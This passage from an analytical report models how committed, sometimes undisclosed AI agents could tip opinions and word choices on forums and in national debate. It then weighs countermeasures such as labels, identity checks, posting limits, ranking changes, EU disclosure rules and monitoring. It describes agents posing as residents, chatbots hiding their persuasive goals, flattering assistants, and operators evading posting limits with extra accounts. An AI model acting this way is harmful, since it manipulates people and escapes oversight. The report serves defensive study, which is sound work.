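The table applies the procedure to three hypothetical settings. The inputs are assumptions unless the text below gives a source. Each range comes from setting all the inputs for the effective share together to their lowest or highest plausible values.

| Setting | Committed agents' effective share, $cE$ | Model | Result | Most important input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work group choosing a term | 5% (2% to 43%) | Naming experiment: 20% to 30% needed | Unlikely to tip unless the agents must keep their term | Whether agents give way |
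| Open forum, choice of words | 10% (0.3% to 47%) | Memory of 12, 10% committed opponents: 25.5% needed | Probably below the threshold | How often people see the agents |
| Open forum, new local question | 10% (0.3% to 47%) | Averaging with attachment to a first view: no threshold | People move 29% of the way (1% to 65%) | How often people see the agents |
| National opinion on a contested issue | 0.4% (0.01% to 3%) | Copying, with a third of people committed to each side: no threshold | Shift of 0.1 percentage points (0 to 0.8) | How many people are already committed |

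**A small work group.** Eight people and two AI agents already use one term for a product, and the agents' model is biased toward another. If people see twice as many messages from an agent as from a colleague (range: one to three times) and give each one three quarters of the weight of a colleague's message (range: half to full), the agents' effective share is 0.3 / 1.1, or 27%.

Current models often adopt a plausible word that others have chosen, so an agent might have only a one-in-five chance of keeping its own term. That would reduce the committed share to about 5%. But if an operator's style guide fixes the agents' term, the share stays at 27%, where the outcome in Centola and colleagues' simulated groups was uncertain. In such a small group, adding or removing one agent changes the share considerably. With the same weights and a fixed term, a single agent would have an effective share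 of 16%, and three would have 36%. The tipping models also leave out managers, who can settle the matter by choosing a term.

**An open forum with undisclosed agents.** On the cycle-lane forum, assume that agents posing as residents hold 5% of the accounts and that people see each one five times as often as a typical person. People can't tell that the agents are AI, so they give them full weight. If half of the agents are committed to the lane, the effective share of committed agents is about 10%. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

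| Input | Assumed value | With a lower value | With a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of accounts, $p$ | 5% | 4.6% at $p$ = 2% | 18% at $p$ = 10% |
| How often people see an agent, $v$ | 5 | 2.5% at $v$ = 1 | 17% at $v$ = 10 |
| Weight, $w$ | 1 | 5.8% at $w$ = 0.5 | Not tested |
| Committed share of agents, $c$ | 50% | 5.2% at $c$ = 25% | 19% at $c$ = 90% |

None of these changes alone reaches the 25.5% needed to replace the forum's usual words. But the choice of model matters just as much. If people followed the last three positions they heard instead of the last 12, and nobody was committed to the old words, the critical mass would be 11.1% and the forum would be close to tipping.

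Few people have firm views on the lane itself, so a smooth model is more suitable. With an assumed openness of 0.8, people move 29% of the way towards the agents' position. That could change the result of a vote if people were already leaning towards the lane, but not if nearly all of them strongly opposed it.

These assumptions imply that agents write 21% of the posts people see, as they might in a forum that someone has deliberately targeted. Detectors flag about 5% of posts on Reddit as a whole. If agents wrote that share and half of them were committed, their effective share would be 2.5%.

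**National opinion on a contested issue.** People hear about such an issue from family, colleagues and the news as well as from social media. If social media supplies 20% of what they hear (range: 10% to 30%), agents write 5% of the social media content (range: 1% to 13%), the weight is 0.75 (range: 0.5 to 1) and half of the agents are committed to the same side (range: 20% to 80%), the effective share is about 0.4%. The 1% is close to the peak that La Cava and colleagues found in Reddit's politics community, and the 13% is Cui's figure for all posts on X.

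Assume also that people are evenly divided, with a third committed to each side. Tipping is then impossible in the memory model with a memory of 12. If a share $z$ is committed to each side, an even split is stable when

$$(1-2z)\,\Phi'(\tfrac{1}{2}) < 1$$

The slope $\Phi'(\tfrac{1}{2})$ is about 2.7 for this memory, so an even split is stable once $z$ exceeds about 32%. Under the copying rule, the agents shift opinion by about 0.1 percentage points, or 0.8 points with every input to the effective share at its highest value.

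With only 10% of people committed to each side, the same agents would shift opinion by about 0.75 points, or 5.5 points at the highest inputs. If people followed majorities instead of copying, an even split would be unstable, so even a very small push could decide which side won.

This estimate leaves out private advice from AI assistants, which may matter more. If assistants supply 1% to 5% of the influence on people's opinions, and people give 20% of the weight to their first view, opinion moves between 5% and 20% of the way to the assistants' position. If that position is 10 points from the average opinion on a 100-point scale, the shift is 0.5 to 2 points. The 1% to 5% is an assumption, but it lies well within the range consistent with Spiro's study of forecasters. This calculation also assumes that the main assistants lean the same way on the issue.

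## Interventions and what each one changes

The formula that estimates how close a network is to tipping also gives a way to judge countermeasures. On the open forum above, the agents committed to the cycle lane have an effective share of 10.4%. The table shows how this share changes when a measure alters one input to the formula.

| Measure | Assumed change | Committed effective share |
|---|---|---|
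| None | – | 10.4% |
| Label agents as AI | Weight falls from 1 to 0.84 | 9.1% |
| Identity checks | Half of the agents lose their accounts | 5.8% |
| Disclose what agents were told to argue | Weight falls from 1 to 0.46 | 5.4% |
| Move half of the agents to a model that leans the other way | Half of the committed agents change sides | 5.2% on each side |
| Limit posting | People see an agent as often as a typical person, not five times as often | 2.5% |
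| Make agents give way to people | Committed share of agents falls from 50% to 10% | 2.1% |

The two weights come from an experiment on labels, described below, and the other changes are assumptions. The table leaves out network structure and monitoring, which the formula doesn't include.

### Correlation: varied models and tests on groups

An operator with many agents can spread them over several models. Suppose agents supply 30% of what people hear and are all committed to A. That is more than the 24% needed to tip people who follow the last 12 positions they heard. If half of the agents run on a model that leans towards B, only 15% of what people hear supports A, and the other 15% supports B, the existing consensus.

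Mixing models works only if they lean in different directions on the question. Mixing the models in Barmettler's study, for example, would not have removed the left-wing lean they shared on the questionnaire. An operator should therefore choose models by their answers to the question at hand, not by which company made them. Mixing also has drawbacks, because some of the models will be worse at the job, and agents firmly committed to opposite sides may prevent people from reaching agreement.

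Testing agents one at a time can miss a collective bias like the one in Ashery and colleagues' naming game. Ten separate runs with a group are enough to expose a strong one, because a group with no bias between two options would end all ten runs on the same option only about once in 500 tries.

A group test may still fail to predict how the agents behave among people. Its result also applies only to the model, question and wording tested, so the operator would have to repeat it after every model update.

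### Commitment: agents that give way

Operators can tell agents to adopt whatever wording the people in a group already use. In the tangram game, this instruction reduced the agents' influence on ideas relative to their influence on words. But an agent that defers to people on everything is a flatterer. *Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) describes an earlier model in which repeated conversations with a flattering chatbot can lead even an ideal reasoner to false beliefs. The agents' shared view may also be right. If a forum believes a wrong accident figure for the proposed cycle lane, an agent that repeats the figure to fit in does more harm than one that corrects it.

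A reasonable rule is for agents to follow others on conventions but keep to the facts when others disagree. This is easy for a product's name but hard in mixed cases, such as a disputed term. The rule also gives little protection on a new question, where conformist agents can amplify a small early lead. They would do less damage if they waited until people had settled the question. People who want to sway a forum won't install the rule in their agents.

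An agent can also take part in a discussion without pushing a position. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) tested a bot that increased the variety of arguments in discussions. Labeling the bot as AI made little difference to the number of distinct arguments people expressed. But in most conditions of one of the two experiments, people rated the discussion as less representative when the bot took part.

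### Effective share: posting limits and identity checks

A posting limit looks like the strongest measure in the table after making agents yield, but operators can get around it by opening more accounts. Among 950 people, 250 agents that post as often as a typical person have the same effective share as 50 agents that post five times as often. A limit therefore needs some control over the number of accounts. If moderators can't tell agents from people, the limit also has to apply to everyone, including the few residents who answer most of the questions.

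Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, propose making accounts harder to fake through measures including cryptographic proof that an account belongs to a person, repeated checks to catch hijacked accounts, and small subscription fees. The swarms they want to counter are sets of AI agents that keep lasting identities, coordinate towards a shared goal while varying their tone, and adapt to people's responses with little human oversight.

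A fee per account deters operators of large networks much more than operators of small ones. At $1 a month per account, a network of 200,000 bots would cost $200,000 a month, but the 250 agents on the cycle-lane forum would cost only $250. A fee high enough to stop those 250 agents would drive away residents first.

Identity checks have more serious drawbacks. Schroeder and colleagues point out that millions of people online have no identity documents, that biometric checks threaten privacy, and that real-name rules endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. They suggest letting people verify themselves once and then post anonymously. This would protect whistleblowers from other users, but people would still have to trust whoever verifies them.

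Even a perfect check that a person owns an account can't prove that the person wrote its posts. Most of the Reddit users who sometimes posted machine-generated comments in La Cava and colleagues' data would presumably pass. The check also wouldn't affect an assistant that advises residents in private.

A few agents may help people coordinate, as simpler bots have done, and a ban would remove that benefit. This is a reason to limit agents' share of the network rather than ban them, although the evidence that language-model agents help comes from a single tangram group.

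### Effective share: ranking rules

A platform can rank posts differently to change how often people see agents, without removing anyone. Researchers have tested ranking changes on real users through browser extensions and collaborations with platforms, but *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) notes that platforms increasingly restrict such access. Researchers therefore test many ideas in simulation first.

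In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a small platform with 500 simulated users. Each user was GPT-4o-mini with a persona based on a respondent to an American election survey. Users could post about a news item, repost, or follow someone. They saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five popular posts from other accounts. Without any intervention, the users sorted themselves by party, a small elite gained most of the followers, and more partisan users received slightly more attention. The researchers then tested six changes, running each one five times.

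| Change | Main effect | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Show posts in order of time | The most-followed user had 56 followers instead of 203 | Partisan users gained more influence |
| Favour posts with few reposts | The most-followed user had 132 followers | None clear |
| Favour posts from the other party | Little | None clear |
| Favour posts that show empathy and reasoning | Follows across party lines rose from about 8% to 13%, and partisan users lost their advantage in attention | Attention concentrated on a few high-scoring posts |
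| Hide follower and repost counts | Little | More following and reposting |
| Hide profiles | Little | None clear |

The results are discouraging because Larooij and Törnberg made each change more extreme than a commercial platform would accept. They suspect the cause is how reposting builds the network. People repost what they react to, and those reposts determine which accounts gain followers.

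The simulation is only indirect evidence about tipping, because it measured who received attention, not whether anyone changed their mind. In each run, all the simulated users also relied on the same model, so they may share a bias. Larooij and Törnberg found similar patterns when they repeated the baseline with a Llama model and a DeepSeek model, so those patterns are less likely to be a quirk of GPT-4o-mini.

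Two of the changes could backfire on a network with real AI agents. Ordering posts by time reduces the advantage of well-connected accounts, but it favours accounts that post constantly. The simulation couldn't show this effect because it picked users to act at random, so no user could post far more than the rest. Promoting posts that show empathy and reasoning may help agents even more directly, since language models can easily write polite, well-reasoned posts.

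Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms discount likes and reposts from fake accounts when ranking posts and sharing revenue. They also warn that a platform flooded with AI posts may fall back on follower counts and verification badges, which would favour celebrities and politicians over ordinary users.

### Weight: does a label make AI less persuasive?

A label could lower the weight people give to agents' posts. Experiments that measure persuasion directly suggest that it hardly does.

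Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in support of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. On average, the messages raised support by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The effect differed by 0.1 points between the AI label and no label (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0). Dividing the ends of that interval by the average shift implies that people gave a labelled message between 82% and 120% of the weight they gave an unlabelled one.

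Nearly everyone who saw the label believed it, so people were not simply ignoring it. Without a label, only 31% thought an AI had written the message, so many readers learned something new from the label. But the word "expert" in the label may have made the AI sound more credible than a plain label would, and Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose policies on which few people have firm views. Older participants were less persuaded by messages labeled as AI-written than by those labeled as human-written.

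Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested labels in chatbot conversations. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults chatted with a GPT-5.6 model that argued for a policy and was instructed to hide that goal. One group saw no disclosure. Another saw the European Union's label for AI-generated content before and during the chat. A third saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would defend.

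| Disclosure | Shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

By the same calculation as before, the AI label left the weight between 84% and 117%, while revealing the instructions cut it to about 46%. The label probably failed because 98% to 99% of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI.

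Revealing instructions works against a campaign, but a shared prior has no instructions to reveal. If a thousand unrelated agents favour the cycle lane because of their training, their operators can truthfully say they gave no instructions about it. The nearest equivalent is a warning that the model is biased, but such warnings have done little to reduce a model's influence. Telling people that their writing assistant was biased did not reduce its effect on their attitudes. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that telling people an AI tended to flatter users slightly lowered their trust in it but had little effect on how far they took its advice.

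Other studies do report that people rate content lower when it is labelled as AI-written. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) cites an experiment in which people judged the same arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-written than when they were labelled as human-written. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found only limited effects beyond the one in its title. These results are compatible with those of Gallegos and colleagues, who note that people's ratings of a political message don't necessarily reflect how much it changes their minds.

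Labels may matter more in a feed that mixes people and agents. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment with Airbnb profiles in which an AI label lowered trust only when people believed that some profiles were written by AI and others by humans. The paper also notes that when only some items carry a warning about disputed content, people find the rest more credible. If AI labels work the same way, labelling honest operators' agents would make dishonest operators' unlabelled agents more convincing.

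People may resist crude attempts at influence. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026), accounts that appeared to be humans or bots gave Reddit users symbolic awards. The awards did not make users more active, and an award from a bot could make them less active if they were told they had won a lottery. But an award is a much weaker influence than an argument, and Oda and colleagues caution that the result may not extend to agents that converse like people.

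Lowering the weight of everything an AI writes also reduces its influence when it is right. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that revealing a chatbot's instructions made people think less of the campaign behind it. People might also think less of a health authority that openly used a chatbot to correct a false rumour.

### What Article 50 requires

Disclosure has been compulsory in the EU since 2 August 2026, when Article 50 of the AI Act began to apply. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, companies that provide AI systems must design them so that people know from the start when they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. The law firm William Fry reports that the Commission's guidelines give bots on social networks as an example.

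Providers must also add machine-readable marks to the text and images their systems generate. Those with systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, and *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reported the end of this grace period. Anthropic had explained in August how it would mark Claude's text, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). Organisations and professionals who publish AI text to inform the public on matters of public interest must label it visibly, unless a person has reviewed its substance or an editor is responsible for it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

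These rules would cover a consultancy that runs undisclosed agents on the cycle-lane forum, but they leave gaps. A resident who pastes in a chatbot's answer is using AI for personal purposes, so the labelling duty doesn't apply. The duty to reveal that people are interacting with an AI covers only systems built for a genuine two-way exchange. An agent that posts without reading replies may therefore escape it, although it is in effect a committed agent. (If a business runs it, the separate rule on published text may still apply.)

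The duties the Commission describes concern whether something is AI, but not which way it leans or how many other accounts run on the same model. In the experiments above, AI had almost the same influence when people knew it was AI. The marks could be more useful for measurement. If they survive copying, a platform could use them instead of detectors to estimate the share of posts that AI writes.

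### Structure: well-placed people with an informed view

A few people in well-connected positions can have a large share of the influence on everyone else. Ghosh and colleagues modelled how such people might free a network from a false belief that flattering chatbots keep reinforcing. Their "aware" members occupy some of the best-connected positions and ignore what others think. They start out uninformed and then move towards the truth at a steady speed $V$. The average belief $m$ of everyone else, with positive values for the false belief, follows

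$$\frac{dm}{dt} = F(m) + Jk\omega\,\big[H_0 - Vt - m\big]$$

Here $F(m)$ is the pull from people's own conversations with chatbots, $J$ is the strength of social influence, $k$ is the average number of contacts, $\omega$ is the share of all links that lead to aware members, and $H_0$ is the belief those members start with. The bracket is the gap between the aware members and everyone else. As this gap widens, the pull towards the truth grows until the state in which people hold the false belief disappears in a fold, as in the tipping models.

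Ghosh and colleagues then asked whether it is better to have many aware members who learn slowly or a few who learn fast. They fixed a budget $B = \omega V$ and found that the time $t_c$ until the fold changes with $\omega$ as

$$\frac{dt_c}{d\omega} = \frac{H_0 - m^*}{B}$$

where $m^*$ is the average belief at the fold. If the aware members start out more mistaken than $m^*$, adding more of them at the same cost delays the change, so a few fast learners work better. Ghosh and colleagues emphasise this case. But the sign reverses if the aware members start out less mistaken than $m^*$. People who hold an informed view from the beginning will often be in that position, and then it is better to have more of them, even if they move more slowly.

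The model is theory without data, and it makes success too easy. The aware members become more extreme without limit, so they pull others ever harder, whereas real people might stop listening to them. The model has a tipping point only if a certain constant is at least 1, but the settings listed for its main example give at most 0.88, so people there would change gradually. The predicted times also fitted poorly on clustered networks, which resemble friendships more than the other networks do.

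Well-placed people can do more to hold back smooth change in opinion than to prevent tipping. Under the copying rule, if they have 16% of the influence and the committed agents have 10%, about 62% of everyone else sides with them in the long run. In the tipping models, committed defenders raise the critical mass only a little. Someone has to decide whose view counts as informed, and a propagandist can recruit popular accounts just as easily.

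Schroeder and colleagues discuss an automated version, in which openly labelled defensive agents post counter-arguments where someone has verified manipulation. They call this perhaps the most dangerous of their proposals, because a government could use such agents to suppress dissent. Too many of these agents would also crowd out human posts with AI ones.

### Monitoring and the cost of reversal

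Near a tipping point, a network takes longer to recover from small disturbances. Suppose a popular thread temporarily raises support for A on a forum where people follow the majority of the last three positions they heard. If $r$ is the share of A in what people hear, each round multiplies the remaining disturbance by about

$$(1-p)\,\Phi'(r) = (1-p)\,6r(1-r)$$

With 5% of the network committed to A, this factor is 0.32, and half of the extra support disappears within a single round. Losing half takes 2.4 rounds with 10% committed, and about nine with 11%, just below the critical mass of 11.1%. Random fluctuations in opinion also become larger and last longer as the committed share approaches the critical mass. A moderator could therefore track how quickly support returns to normal after a burst of posts, counting only people's positions.

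The sign appears late, since recovery is still fairly quick at 10%. It can also be a false alarm, because opinion drifts slowly under the copying rule, which has no threshold. A new version of a popular model can also change the lean of thousands of agents overnight, leaving no time for a slow build-up. Retesting the agents' leanings whenever a major model changes would give an earlier warning than watching opinion alone.

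Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to scan continuously for accounts that act together in statistically unlikely ways, with public audits and access for independent researchers. They also propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities and other organisations that would share evidence across borders. They acknowledge that operators will learn to imitate genuine grassroots movements, which also tend to post in sudden bursts. These detectors are built to find coordinated campaigns, so they may miss unrelated agents that share a bias but never communicate.

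Early detection is valuable because of hysteresis, which means that removing the agents after people have moved to A does not bring back B. In the same memory model, reducing the agents' effective share from 12% to 11% in time prevents everyone from moving to A. After the move, restoring B would require people committed to it to supply 11.1% of what others hear if the agents are removed, or 14.2% if the agents stay at 12%. Opinions may be easier to restore than conventions if people are still attached to their first view.
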